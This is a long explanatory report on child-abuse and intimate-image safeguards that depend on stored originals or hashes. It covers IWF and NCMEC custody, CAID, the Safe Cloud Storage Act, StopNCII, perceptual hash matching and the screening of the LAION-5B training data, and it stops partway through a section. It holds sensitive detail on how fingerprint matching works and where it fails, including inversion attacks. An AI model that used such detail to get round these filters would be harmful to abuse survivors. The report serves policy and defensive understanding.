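# Safety mechanisms that require keeping a copy of the harm they prevent

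## How a safeguard comes to depend on the material it blocks

A safeguard here means any mechanism that detects, blocks or removes prohibited material, or that tests whether a system will produce it. Many of the safeguards that keep such material off the internet use software to compare each new file with examples that somebody has already collected. These safeguards therefore depend on a store of the material they exist to suppress, or of something computed from it. The store can leak, its keeper may have no legal right to hold it, and its existence may wrong the people the safeguard protects.

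Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos that show the sexual abuse of children, is the clearest case. British police add the images they find during investigations to the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), which now holds millions of unique files, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Assessors at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery and gets it removed, view and grade each image they receive from CAID or find in their own searches. Their software computes a short code from the file only after that review, as the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains. The code joins a list, and a platform that subscribes to the list can refuse any upload with a matching code, even though nobody at the platform has seen the image. The list had grown to 3,224,085 codes by the end of 2025,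 according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*.

The platform doesn't store the picture, but somebody had to keep it long enough to look at it and run the algorithm, and the police still keep it in CAID. Euronews (2022) reported that the IWF computed codes for one batch of a million images from the police database.

### Four uses

Matching known items is the oldest and simplest of the uses that create this dependence, but it misses new material. British border officers can scan a traveller's phone for CAID files in about 15 seconds, but according to the government factsheet, a phone holding only abuse imagery not yet in CAID would pass. *CaseLinker* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing reports of internet crimes against children, finds the same gap in the matching systems that the large platforms run.

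The usual way to fill that gap is to train a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to judge whether new material belongs to a category. Thorn's *Technical Innovation* (2025) compares it to an email spam filter, which learns from past messages how to sort new ones. Thorn is an American nonprofit that sells detection software to platforms. By its account, a single alert from its classifier at the photo site Flickr led to 2,000 previously unknown abuse images and the rescue of a child. *Introducing Safer Predict* (2025) says that Thorn trains its image and video models on confirmed CSAM from partners, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives American reports of such material. Thorn contrasts this with general moderation tools that may combine age-recognition data with adult pornography, which it argues "differs drastically" from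 CSAM. Thorn has a product to sell, but the disagreement is substantive and recurs whenever someone proposes training without the real material.

Testing a safeguard can also require the material it blocks. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested whether two matching algorithms that Facebook had just released would work on the files police actually encounter. They ran the algorithms on 225,887 images and 3,366 videos from ten Australian investigations. Police had reviewed every file by hand and marked it as child exploitation material. Some of the tests also used lawful pornography and ordinary photographs, but lawful files alone could not have answered the main question.

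Testing an AI image generator creates a different dependence. The tester may start with no prohibited material, but has to try to make the generator produce CSAM to find out whether it will, and each time the model's defences fail, the test creates an illegal image. Digit, a technology news site, reported that criminal liability for creating or possessing the material had kept British developers from running such tests. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* described the government's remedy, an amendment that lets "authorised testers" examine models before release.

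The last use is preventing deleted material from coming back. A platform that erases every trace of an image cannot recognise it when somebody uploads it again. *Statement* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, counts the fear of such a return among the burdens on people whose intimate images others have shared without consent. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) recommends that certain services check uploads against a database such as StopNCII. An adult who fears exposure can use StopNCII to compute codes from intimate pictures on their own device, and only the codes leave it. NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for images of people under 18. With both services, the person in the picture keeps the original instead of the police or a charity, but somebody must still have it when the codes are computed.

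Deleting personal records raises the same difficulty. A company that must erase a person's details and never collect them again has to keep a record of who that person is. This record is called a suppression list.

### From the original to a code

An original is the prohibited image, text or record itself, not something computed from it. It is the only stored form that serves every use, because a person can look at it to settle a dispute, an engineer can train or test a system on it, and software can compute the other forms from it. If it leaks, it also does the full harm that the safeguard is meant to prevent.

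At the other extreme is a short code that ideally reveals nothing about the picture. The strictest version is the cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a standard algorithm for computing one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits (zeros and ones). According to Barker's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, written for the US standards institute NIST, any change to the input will, with very high probability, give a different result. This makes the hash ideal for recognising exact copies but useless for anything else. Files change constantly as people share them, often because a service converts them to another format, and the new file's hash bears no resemblance to the old one. Dalins and colleagues point out that this burdens police, because every time software fails to recognise a picture that police have already seen, another officer has to look at it.

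A perceptual hash, or fingerprint, is a short code computed from an image so that similar-looking images get similar codes. The IWF and Thorn also call cryptographic hashes fingerprints, but this report does not, because the difference matters here. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) describes a method simple enough to do by hand. It turns the picture grey, shrinks it, lays a grid over it and averages the brightness inside each square. Each square then gets a 1 if it is lighter than the average of the whole picture or a 0 if it is darker, and the digits are joined to form the hash. Converting the file to another format barely changes the brightness of the squares, so the digits stay nearly the same.

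Custodians often compute both cryptographic hashes and fingerprints because the two do different jobs. The IWF's *Creating IntelliGrade* lists three cryptographic formats for its codes and one fingerprint, PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College in 2009.

### One match by hand

Suppose the grid is four squares by four, so each fingerprint has 16 bits. The first line below comes from an image on a list, and the second from a new upload.

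```
listed image   0110 1001 1100 0011
new upload     0110 1101 1100 0001
```

Reading along the two lines, the digits disagree in the sixth place and the fifteenth and nowhere else. The number of disagreements is the Hamming distance, in this case 2. Dividing by the length of the code gives the normalised Hamming distance, which allows comparison between codes of different lengths. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, write it as

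δ(x, y) = (1/k) × Σ |hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)|, summed over i = 1 to k,

where x and y are the two images, k is the number of bits, and hᵢ(x) is the i-th bit of the fingerprint of x. Each place where the bits agree adds 0 to the sum and each place where they differ adds 1, so δ = 2/16 = 0.125. Software declares a match when δ falls below a threshold that the operator has chosen. With a threshold of 0.2 the upload matches and the platform blocks it. With a threshold of 0.1 it goes through.

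Sixteen bits would be too few in practice. If the bits of unrelated images behaved like coin tosses, two such images would differ in about 8 of the 16 bits on average, but roughly one pair in 94 would differ in 3 or fewer and pass the 0.2 test by chance. Against a list of three million images, each innocent upload would produce about 30,000 false matches.

Real fingerprints are longer. PDQ, the image algorithm that Dalins and colleagues tested and that Take It Down uses, produces 256 bits. Its makers treat two fingerprints that differ in 30 bits or fewer as a confident match, while two random fingerprints differ in 128 bits on average. (The project's own notes, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, put the cut-off at 31.) Thirty bits out of 256 is about 0.117, so the pair in the worked example, at 0.125, would narrowly miss. Each PDQ fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so fingerprints for the roughly three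 million still images on the IWF's list would fit in less than 100 megabytes.

The coin-toss calculation makes the method look more accurate than it is, however, because real pictures resemble one another more than random coin tosses do. *MONET* (2026), which describes the assembly of a large image collection for training AI, used a 64-bit fingerprint to remove duplicates and found unrelated images whose codes differed by a single bit. The images shared a coarse layout and similar colours, which are all that this kind of fingerprint records. Ofcom notes that two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

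A fingerprint match is therefore strong evidence, not proof. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of ways to tell authentic media from AI-generated media, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) rule out fingerprinting for high-confidence results but see value in it for manual forensic work. That work requires a person to examine the suspect file, and if nobody has kept the original, there may be nothing to compare it with.

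Fingerprints have a second weakness, which appears when an operator wants to change algorithms. Davis and Rosen (2019), announcing PDQ's release in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, present it as an advantage that a company can recognise a copy or near-copy from the short codes alone, without holding the original. This is true only while the same algorithm stays in use. According to Ofcom, nobody knows how to convert a database of fingerprints from one algorithm to another, so an operator that wants a better algorithm must return to the originals or start again from nothing.

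### Embeddings and trained weights

An embedding is a list of numbers by which a neural network represents the content of an image or text. The network has learned from many examples to give similar things similar lists, so software can compare two images by measuring the distance between their lists. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes a method that turns an embedding into a fingerprint. It takes 768 numbers for each image from a network called DINOv2, condenses them to 96, and converts those into a 96-bit code. A fingerprint of this kind is roughly an embedding with most of the detail removed. *MONET*'s second pass uses an embedding because the extra detail helps it catch near-copies that the fingerprint misses. But embeddings take up more space, can be compared only with others from the same network, and give more detail to anyone attempting inversion, the reconstruction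 of an approximate original from what was stored.

Trained weights are the numbers inside a classifier that are adjusted during training. Once training ends, the classifier runs without the examples, so a developer can give it to a platform that has never held one. Of the four forms, only trained weights can flag an image unlike any single item in the collection, which is why Thorn sells a classifier alongside its matching service. The classifier outputs a likelihood, which does not show which past image a new one resembles or whether the file is illegal. Thorn says its classifier has marked 6.7 million files as *potential* CSAM, whereas its matching service has found almost 11 million files that correspond to known items. A developer who wants to correct the classifier's mistakes or train a successor will usually need labelled examples again.

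### Three materials, three kinds of risk

Abuse imagery is the hardest of the materials to keep because possessing it is itself an offence. In the UK, it is a crime to create, possess or distribute it, and the government factsheet states that this includes images made by AI. Even for protective work, an organisation may hold originals only if the law or the authorities allow it.

Personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, is ordinarily lawful to hold for a proper purpose, but keeping it too long or letting it reach the wrong people can breach privacy. Intimate images of adults also fall into this category, since the people in them are trying to prevent exposure. Reducing the data to a code, or hash, may not end the holder's obligations. Ofcom warns that hashes of personal data "are personal data too", which affects how they can be stored and shared.

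Copyright gives owners control over reproduction, so an operator who stores a copyrighted song or novel to help a filter recognise it may infringe the right that the filter is meant to protect. Operators can avoid this problem if they get the owners' permission. YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted music and video, relies on samples that the owners themselves upload. A memorisation filter, which stops a language model from repeating passages of its training data word for word, needs those passages or an index of them, and their owners may never have given permission.

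People who build and regulate safeguards deal with this dependence in three ways. The first is to leave the originals with custodians, which the law or the authorities allow to hold them for protective work, and have everyone else rely on those custodians. The second is to keep only fingerprints and delete the originals or never collect them. The third is to keep none of the material and to build and test the safeguard on proxy data, which is lawful or harmless material that stands in for it.

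## The case for keeping originals with authorised custodians

Supporters of custodians accept that a store of abuse imagery is dangerous, but they argue that a list of codes cannot be corrected using the codes alone. They say somebody has to go back to the original picture if a grader may have made a mistake, engineers want to replace an algorithm, or police are still looking for the child. They would rather trust a few supervised bodies with the pictures than every company that runs a filter.

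The most important custodians here are NCMEC in the United States and, in Britain, the IWF and the police forces behind CAID. NCMEC's analysts had labelled more than 77.1 million files by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The Home Office developed CAID with police and technology companies and launched it in December 2014. Every British force now uses it, according to the government guidance *Child abuse image database (CAID)* (2024), and police bodies, not the Home Office, are responsible for the data.

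### Why somebody must be able to look again

Police collections contain files that do not belong on a blocking list. In 2025 IWF assessors reviewed more than 600,000 images and videos from CAID and judged a significant proportion not criminal. Some did not meet the threshold in UK law, and in others the assessors could not be completely sure that the person was a child. If the IWF had computed codes from the whole batch without reviewing it, platforms would have blocked lawful pictures and might have reported the people who uploaded them. Nobody could have found the error from the codes alone, because the code of a wrongly listed holiday photograph looks like any other.

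Images of 16- and 17-year-olds circulate widely, and an assessor who cannot tell from the picture whether someone is 17 or 19 needs to know who the person is. According to the IWF's *Ages of Children Identified*, CAID helps confirm the ages of older victims because police may already have identified them. The IWF says one such piece of intelligence can lead an analyst to remove hundreds of web addresses showing a single older victim.

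Custodians also need originals because standards change. In October 2025 the IWF began to grade some pictures as "exploitative", meaning that they sexualise or victimise a child without breaking UK law. In just over two months its staff placed more than 72,000 images in the new category, including some they had earlier passed as lawful, which they could not have regraded without the pictures themselves. Some older codes in the IWF's statistics also lack the type of activity shown, because the software could not record it at the time, and nobody can work it out from a cryptographic hash alone.

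The same applies when an algorithm becomes obsolete, because only a body that has kept the pictures can compute new fingerprints from them.

The most serious reason to keep originals is that police have not found all the children in them. CAID lets investigators match faces, objects, locations and school uniforms across the whole collection, so a detail in one force's seizure may explain a picture that another force seized years earlier. Investigators cannot make these matches from image fingerprints, which lose details such as the crest on a school blazer. Jacques (2020) reported in *CAID* that the database had supported the identification of 2,190 victims in 723,553 images during its first five years. That is about 330 images per victim, which helps explain why police want to pool them. The figures do not show how many of these victims police would have found without the stored images.

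Europol, the EU's police agency, works from a similar store. Identity Week's *Europol taskforce identifies 12 children of child sexual exploitation* describes a meeting in The Hague at which specialists examined hundreds of datasets, tentatively identified 12 children and sent 204 leads to national authorities. Europol's system had processed more than 118 million unique files since 2016. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 12 tentative identifications came from one meeting and the file count covers about a decade.

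### One image, from a platform to the list

Suppose a user in Britain uploads a new abuse image to an American platform, and the platform's classifier flags it. Federal law requires American companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it. Of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received in 2025, 77% concerned users outside the United States. Reports from companies that year contained 61.8 million files.

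NCMEC's software first compares the new file with files its staff have already labelled. This one matches nothing, so an analyst opens it and records the type of content, the child's estimated age range and any other detail that might help police judge the urgency. NCMEC then refers the report to the country where the upload seems to have happened, if the platform has supplied enough information to identify it. More than 10% of industry reports in 2025 lacked that information. Amazon AI Services sent over 1.1 million reports of potential CSAM it had detected in datasets for training AI, but they contained nothing about an offender or victim that police could act on. NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved in early 2026.

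In Britain the National Crime Agency, which leads work against organised crime, uploads images from such reports to the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), where police forces can use them. Trained officers grade each image with help from an AI classifier, and any force that later seizes a copy can reuse the grade. The *Child abuse image database (CAID)* guidance includes police feedback that a case of 10,000 images, which once took up to three days to review, takes an hour after matching. The Home Office chose that comment to promote the system, and it does not come from a controlled trial.

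An IWF assessor may then receive the image from CAID. The assessor decides whether it is criminal, gives it one of the three severity levels in the British sentencing guidelines, and records the age and sex of each child. A quality assurance team of five, which reports to a different director from the rest of the hotline, checks the grading for accuracy and consistency. The software then computes the code.

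In 2025 the IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos that showed child sexual abuse and added 317,101 of them to its list as new. Staff reviewed the other 197,730 to check earlier work or add detail, so more than a third of the assessments went into maintaining the list. Assessors also record details that let one entry serve several legal systems with different definitions, including those of the UK, the US, Canada and Australia.

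The custodian then shares the code but not the picture. Fifty-four IWF members subscribed to its list in 2025, and the IWF also sends its codes back to CAID. NCMEC keeps a separate list and adds a code only after its analysts review the file at least three times. By the end of 2025, it had shared more than 12.1 million codes with 78 companies. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to NCMEC, so most companies registered to report abuse imagery do not take the list that would help them recognise it, and the custodians cannot make them use it.

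The platform that made the report must preserve the image for a year. CAID keeps it for much longer, since its purpose is to hold all the material that British police have detected, and the published guidance sets no date for removing images.

### Developing a classifier at arm's length

Thorn trains classifiers on CSAM without being a custodian. An engineer building an ordinary image classifier can open the files it got wrong, notice that most of them are, say, badly lit, and retrain it with better examples. Thorn's engineers cannot open the files, so when a model performs worse than expected, they have to wait for feedback from a partner authorised to store and review the images. David Rust-Smith, a senior machine learning engineer at Thorn, told Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that this arrangement "limits the velocity"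 of the work.

Rust-Smith gave no figure for the delay, but it grows with each round of correction. If a partner took a week to answer each question and a model needed ten rounds, the engineers would wait ten weeks, and platforms would run the older model in the meantime. The engineers probably also lose some information, because a partner's description of an error is less informative than seeing it.

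Thorn's products show that a developer can work like this, but other developers may not be able to. Rust-Smith said that Thorn has to "rely heavily on strong relationships with partners", which a university group or a new company may not have. Thorn would also do more of its own testing of AI models if the law on possessing and creating the material were clearer.

The British government has tried bringing the software to the images. Companies propose tools to a Home Office programme, and officials select some for evaluation. According to the *Online child sexual abuse and exploitation OCSAE Innovation Lab privacy notice*, a tool that needs real abuse imagery to give realistic results goes onto the lab's own system, which holds images from the Child Abuse Image Database. Any other tool goes onto a separate cloud system. This arrangement allows a finished product to be tested on real images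 without giving its maker a collection. Whether it would help with training is less clear, because an engineer may need to study hundreds of mistakes before there is a product to evaluate.

### Who may see what

Custody makes sense only if few people can reach the originals. In Britain, what a person can reach depends on the job.

| Who | What reaches them | What they use it for |
|---|---|---|
| UK police forces and the National Crime Agency | Originals and case details in CAID | Investigating offenders and identifying victims |
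| Foreign police and Interpol | Images of identified victims, through the National Crime Agency | Protecting children abroad |
| IWF assessors | Images from CAID and from the IWF's own searches | Grading images and creating codes |
| Companies that offer tools to police | An evaluation on the lab's system | Showing that a tool works on real material |
| Border officers | An alert that a device contains a known file | Deciding whether to refer the traveller to police |
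| Platforms that subscribe to the list | Codes and some grading details | Blocking uploads |

The border scan exposes its user to the least material. Its software downloads nothing and does not show the officer the picture, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. The controls within CAID are harder for outsiders to judge. The government's guidance is less specific than American legislation. It calls the database secure and lists who works with it, but does not describe its encryption, access logs or user vetting.

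### The REPORT Act and the Safe Cloud Storage Act

The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, requires companies to preserve the material in a report to NCMEC for a year, up from 90 days. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that the old limit had been too short for police to pursue many cases. The Act also requires companies to secure this material in line with the cybersecurity framework of the US standards institute NIST, and lets them keep it longer than a year to help prevent exploitation.

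Custody is less concentrated than its supporters suggest. Just over 300 companies sent reports to NCMEC in 2025, and each had to hold the reported material for a year. So there are hundreds of temporary collections in addition to NCMEC's, held by companies whose main business is not custody.

Police departments also hold abuse imagery as evidence, and many still keep it on devices such as thumb drives, according to the Office of Rep. Dean, a sponsor of the Safe Cloud Storage Act. The Act limits the legal liability of cloud companies that store this imagery for police and prosecutors. The president signed it on 2 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026).

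In return for the protection, a vendor has to accept controls on access. The Senate's version from May, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7834* (2026), from July, set almost the same ones:

- The vendor's staff may open the material only with the police agency's consent, and only for maintenance, technical help or running forensic tools.
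- The vendor must give access to as few employees as possible and keep a list of those who have had it.
- It must encrypt the material end to end in storage and transfer, or use an equivalent standard.
- The material must stay in the United States unless the agency agrees to a transfer for an investigation.
- An independent auditor must examine the vendor's security every year, and the vendor must promptly fix any problem that the audit finds.

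Two of these controls are weaker than they sound. End-to-end encryption normally means that the storage company cannot read the files, but a forensic tool has to read a picture to analyse it. If the vendor runs such tools in its cloud, its systems must handle the picture unencrypted. The staff list includes names but need not show which files each person opened. The NIST security controls that the auditor uses do cover logging, so a good audit should catch a vendor that keeps no such record. The Senate's version also requires the auditor to check the staff limits and the encryption, while the House committee's version mentions only the general security standard.

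Bureaucracy Times' *The Safe Cloud Storage Act's “Approved Vendors” Are Approved by Nobody* (2026), written before the signing, objects to the Act's central term because no government body certifies an "approved vendor" first. A company becomes one by contracting with a police agency, then notifies the Justice Department by letter. The criticism is fair, and neither version of the bill requires the vendor to send its audit results to the government. However, the liability shield in both versions doesn't protect a vendor from claims or charges for negligence, recklessness or intentional misconduct. That gives vendors a reason to be careful, but a survivor can sue over a leak only after learning of it, and neither version requires the vendor to tell the people in the pictures.

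Both versions set a minimum retention period but no maximum, so nobody has a duty to delete the evidence. An agency must keep it for as long as its own rules require. If it has no such rules, it must keep the evidence at least until the time limit for prosecution has passed or any sentence, including later review of the conviction, has ended. If the agency stops paying, the vendor must preserve the files until another authority can take them. These rules are sensible for evidence, since a prisoner's appeal may depend on it.

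### Breaches and insiders

NCMEC's report for 2025, the IWF's account of its methods and the government's guidance on CAID mention no breach of the collections and no misuse by staff. This is weak reassurance, because the documents describe the custodians' work and are not security reviews, and an insider who copied a file might go unnoticed.

Insiders are also harder to guard against than burglars. Encryption protects a stolen disk, but it does not stop a person whose job is to open the pictures. Custodians can restrict such people to the files they need, record what they open and have somebody else review the records. A company can replace a stolen password, but if those measures fail and a picture spreads, nobody can recall it.

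### Survivors' consent

The child in the picture did not agree to its making, and the custodians' published accounts do not describe anyone asking the survivor before storing it, grading it or using it to improve software. In both versions of the Safe Cloud Storage Act, "consent" means the police agency's consent. Custodians accept that looking at an image does harm. The IWF treats every view as a further victimisation and values its list partly because it reduces viewing "even by those working to remove it".

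The reply to this objection is very strong for children whom police have not identified. Nobody can ask them for consent, and a rule requiring it would mean deleting the pictures of the children investigators most need to find.

When police have already identified a survivor, custodians can point out that deleting their own copy of an image would not take it out of circulation. One child's images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. But platforms block those copies using codes computed from the images, so the continuing circulation mainly justifies keeping the codes. It justifies keeping the images only to the extent that somebody may need them to check an entry or compute a new code.

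Many survivors turn to custodians for help. NCMEC received more than 5,700 reports directly from victims in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024, and the IWF runs a service through which children can ask for their own images to be removed. Such a request is good evidence that the person wants the image off the internet, but not that they agree to its permanent storage or its use in training a classifier. Survivors can also have their own reasons for wanting an original to exist. Both versions of the Safe Cloud Storage Act preserve victims' ability to request access, under federal law, to the material that shows them during criminal proceedings.

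The objection is strongest against using the originals to train classifiers. Custodians could ask identified survivors who are now adults for permission, and a classifier trained on a very large collection would work almost as well if some of them refused. But the question may distress a person who has tried to leave the abuse behind, so custodians would need a way for survivors to state their wishes without first receiving an unexpected letter.

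The IWF's new category can include a lawful photograph of a child if the same child also appears in known or suspected exploitation imagery. The IWF developed the category for internal use but intends to share it with companies, which could then block such pictures. Some survivors may welcome this protection, but others may dislike having ordinary childhood photographs added to a collection of abuse images. The IWF does not mention asking them in its description of the category.

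### The people who review the images

Custody also harms the people who view the material, and it concentrates that harm on a small group. The IWF has 14 image assessors. If they had divided the 514,831 abuse images and videos of 2025 equally, each would have graded about 36,800, or roughly 160 per working day, excluding the CAID files that turned out not to be criminal.

The available accounts of how this work affects people are mostly testimony. Protect Children, a Finnish organisation whose analysts have assessed more than 3 million abuse images, quotes one analyst who says that "some days can be especially heavy" but also calls the work "the most important and rewarding work I have ever done". The analyst's employer selected those words, and people who had left because of the work might have said something different. Forensic Focus' article *Into The Light Index 2025* says that digital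 investigators confront such evidence "often at great personal cost". The index it discusses draws on population surveys, police statistics, helplines and image collections, so it measures the abuse of children, not the health of investigators.

Custodians reply that a shared collection reduces how often people have to view the material. Of the 55.7 million images and videos that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025, about 34.5 million (62%) were repeats of other files in the same year's reports. Software can recognise a repeat once a person has labelled the first copy, so analysts can concentrate on new material. Without custodians, moderators at each platform might have to judge the same image separately, often with less training and support.

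However, the saving depends on the code and the recorded grade, so it would continue if the custodian deleted the picture after the first review. Keeping the original allows further reviews, but each one exposes another member of staff. The IWF limits this exposure by collecting less information about videos, which can last more than an hour. Its assessors record the details of each child in an image, but for each of the 175,011 videos on its list they record only the highest severity and a few general markers, such as whether it was made with AI.

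## The case for keeping only fingerprints

Custodians need originals to grade pictures, correct mistakes and search for children. A photo-sharing site only has to decide whether to accept an upload, and a fingerprint is enough for that. People who favour fingerprints conclude that anyone whose only job is to block an item should hold only its fingerprint, which can't be viewed as a picture. A thief who steals a platform's list then gets rows of digits instead of images of abuse that could be recirculated.

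The argument goes further for intimate images of adults than for abuse imagery, where a custodian can still keep the originals behind the list, because no central body needs to receive the adult's picture. A woman whose former partner is threatening to publish a photograph has good reason not to send it to a stranger, even one who works for a charity, and she doesn't have to if her own phone computes the fingerprint. She also decides whether the fingerprint goes on the list, which answers much of the objection about consent that custodians struggle to meet.

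### From the victim's device to the platform

StopNCII, which Meta developed with the British charity SWGfL, works this way for adults. Its *FAQ* and its guide *How StopNCII.org Works* describe the procedure:

1. The person selects up to 20 intimate pictures or videos of themselves on their own device.
2. Software in the browser computes a code for each one. For a photograph this is a fingerprint, using PDQ or PhotoDNA. For a video it is MD5, a cryptographic hash.
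3. The device sends the codes to StopNCII, and the person receives a case number and a PIN. They do not have to give a name, email address or phone number.
4. StopNCII passes the codes to the platforms that take part, and later to any that join.
5. Each platform computes the same kind of code for its users' uploads and looks for matches. When it finds one, it checks whether the picture breaks its rules and, if so, removes it.

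Once the code is on the list, the person can delete the picture and matching will continue. Videos get weaker protection, because MD5 recognises only exact copies. The *FAQ* therefore suggests taking a few screenshots and submitting those as well.

Take It Down, NCMEC's service for images of people under 18, also computes the fingerprint on the user's device. Hawkes and colleagues found a program for computing PDQ fingerprints in the files behind its web page. Their own copy of PDQ gave the same result as the part of the fingerprint that the site displays. The site also assures users that nobody can recreate a picture from its fingerprint, but the same researchers' inversion experiments cast doubt on this.

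British children have another option, Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. According to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, staff assess the child's picture before adding its code to the list. Platforms can therefore trust the entry more, but the child has to let a stranger see the picture.

Demand has grown quickly for services that receive only fingerprints, not the pictures themselves. Take It Down received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 fingerprints in 2023, according to Hawkes and colleagues, and more than 166,000 fingerprints in 2024, according to the Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*. In 2025 it received over 130,000 submissions covering more than 273,000 images and videos, about three times as many items as in 2023, according to NCMEC. StopNCII was protecting two million images from 785,000 cases by November 2025, according to the UK Safer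 Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025), almost double the number a year earlier. The IWF's assessors would need nearly four years to review two million images at their 2025 pace.

All these figures count requests for help, not the uploads that platforms blocked as a result, so they are better evidence that people need help than that the blocking works.

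### Ofcom extends matching to more services

Until 2026, British platforms could choose whether to check uploads for adults' intimate images. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) recommends such checks for services at high risk of intimate image abuse if they mainly host pornography, store and share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK. It also recommends them for large services at medium risk. Services should check existing content within a reasonable time, and new uploads before UK users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. The measure applies only to content that users communicate publicly.

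It came into force on 30 September 2026. By late October, Ofcom had contacted 25 services that it considered high-risk, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several were adopting StopNCII's system. Several others had blocked visitors from the UK, which spares them the work of matching but doesn't stop people abroad from seeing a British victim's pictures. Ofcom was investigating the providers of two adult services, which it did not name.

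On 16 November 2026 the online safety minister, Ian Murray, laid further changes before Parliament. They recommend matching against known child sexual abuse material on more services, including pornography sites where users upload the content, and matching against known terrorist material (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*). Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they cannot apply before 2027.

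The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced these changes as laws that "force" pornography sites to use the technology. That is slightly overstated, because the codes recommend ways to meet a legal duty and a provider may meet it by other means. But a provider that rejects matching has to show that its alternative works, and a small company may find it easier to take a list. The IWF already offers small businesses a ready-made matching tool, *Image Intercept*.

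Some survivors think the rules still ask too much of victims. One told STV News that responsibility should lie with the sites and their moderators. The article, *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, also describes women who feel they must trawl the internet for pictures of themselves. Ofcom's Jess Smith replied that under the new measure a victim needs to report an image only once.

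Smith's reply holds for a victim who has the picture and fears it will appear on a participating platform. Someone secretly filmed by a partner may have no copy, and StopNCII cannot compute a code without one. To get protection, that person must first find the recording online and save a copy. Ofcom's measure helps somewhat, because a platform that learns of an abusive image missing from its database should take reasonable steps to add it. If platforms did this reliably, one complaint to one site could protect the victim on many others.

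### Screening training data that nobody may open

Developers of AI image generators collect billions of pictures from the web, some of which show child abuse. A developer cannot lawfully hire people to search the collection for those pictures, but software can discard every file whose fingerprint is on a custodian's list without displaying any images.

The best-known example is LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion web links and captions that the German nonprofit LAION published in 2022. It contains no pictures, so anyone training a model on it downloads them from the links. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined it in 2023. He began with the entries that LAION had automatically scored as most likely to be unsafe, and used PhotoDNA to compare the linked pictures with known abuse imagery. He then used embeddings to search for other pictures that resembled the matches. The Canadian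 Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such material, helped verify the results.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links had stopped working and no list of known imagery is complete. LAION withdrew the dataset that December. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from the IWF and other partners. LAION could not recall copies people had already downloaded or alter models trained on them.

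Fingerprints let Thiel search a collection that he could not lawfully inspect. He also needed embeddings to find pictures that were not on the fingerprint lists, and then he needed people with legal permission to look at what he found.

Screening by developers has since distorted the most widely quoted statistic on AI and child abuse. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* covered the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would create voluntary screening guidance. The article attributed to NCMEC a count of nearly half a million reports of "AI-generated" CSAM in the first half of 2025. The total for all of 2024 was below 70,000. A reader would naturally conclude that offenders were producing far more synthetic imagery.

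Over the full year, NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI, and more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's screening of training data. Those reports concerned material going into AI systems and did not show that anyone had used AI to make it. If the first half of the year resembled the whole, nearly three-quarters of the reports in the newspaper's count were of this kind.

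There was still a real increase. More than 182,000 reports in 2025 involved offenders who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it, over two and a half times the number of AI-related reports of every kind in 2024.

NCMEC does not say whether Amazon used fingerprints, a classifier or both, or how many of the suspected files its analysts confirmed. The reports also do not show how much prohibited material is in other developers' training data. A company that screens carefully will send more reports than one that never looks, so a high count may be a sign of careful screening. Amazon's more recent, fuller reports can also lead NCMEC to ask hosting companies to take material down. Removing a file from the site that hosts it protects the child better than deleting it from one developer's dataset, because the next developer to collect pictures from that site will not pick it up.

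### What a list cannot catch

Matching doesn't catch new material, but that hardly matters to an adult who has the one photograph a former partner is threatening to post, since that is the photograph the list needs to cover. For a child whose abuse began last week, the list is no help until somebody finds the first image. Ofcom acknowledges this gap in its November changes and also recommends separate technology to detect abuse images that nobody has yet identified.

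StopNCII works only on participating platforms, which include Google, Reddit, Pornhub and X, according to Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses*. It does not cover encrypted messaging, although Ofcom counts instant messaging among the sectors at particularly high risk. According to the *FAQ*, matching may also miss an edited copy, and the victim then has to submit that version separately.

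### Entries that nobody can check

NCMEC's analysts review a picture before sharing its hash, but nobody at StopNCII does, because StopNCII never receives the picture. Under Ofcom's measure, a hash is "verified" if, when it entered the database, somebody had determined that the image was intimate image abuse, and "unverified" otherwise.

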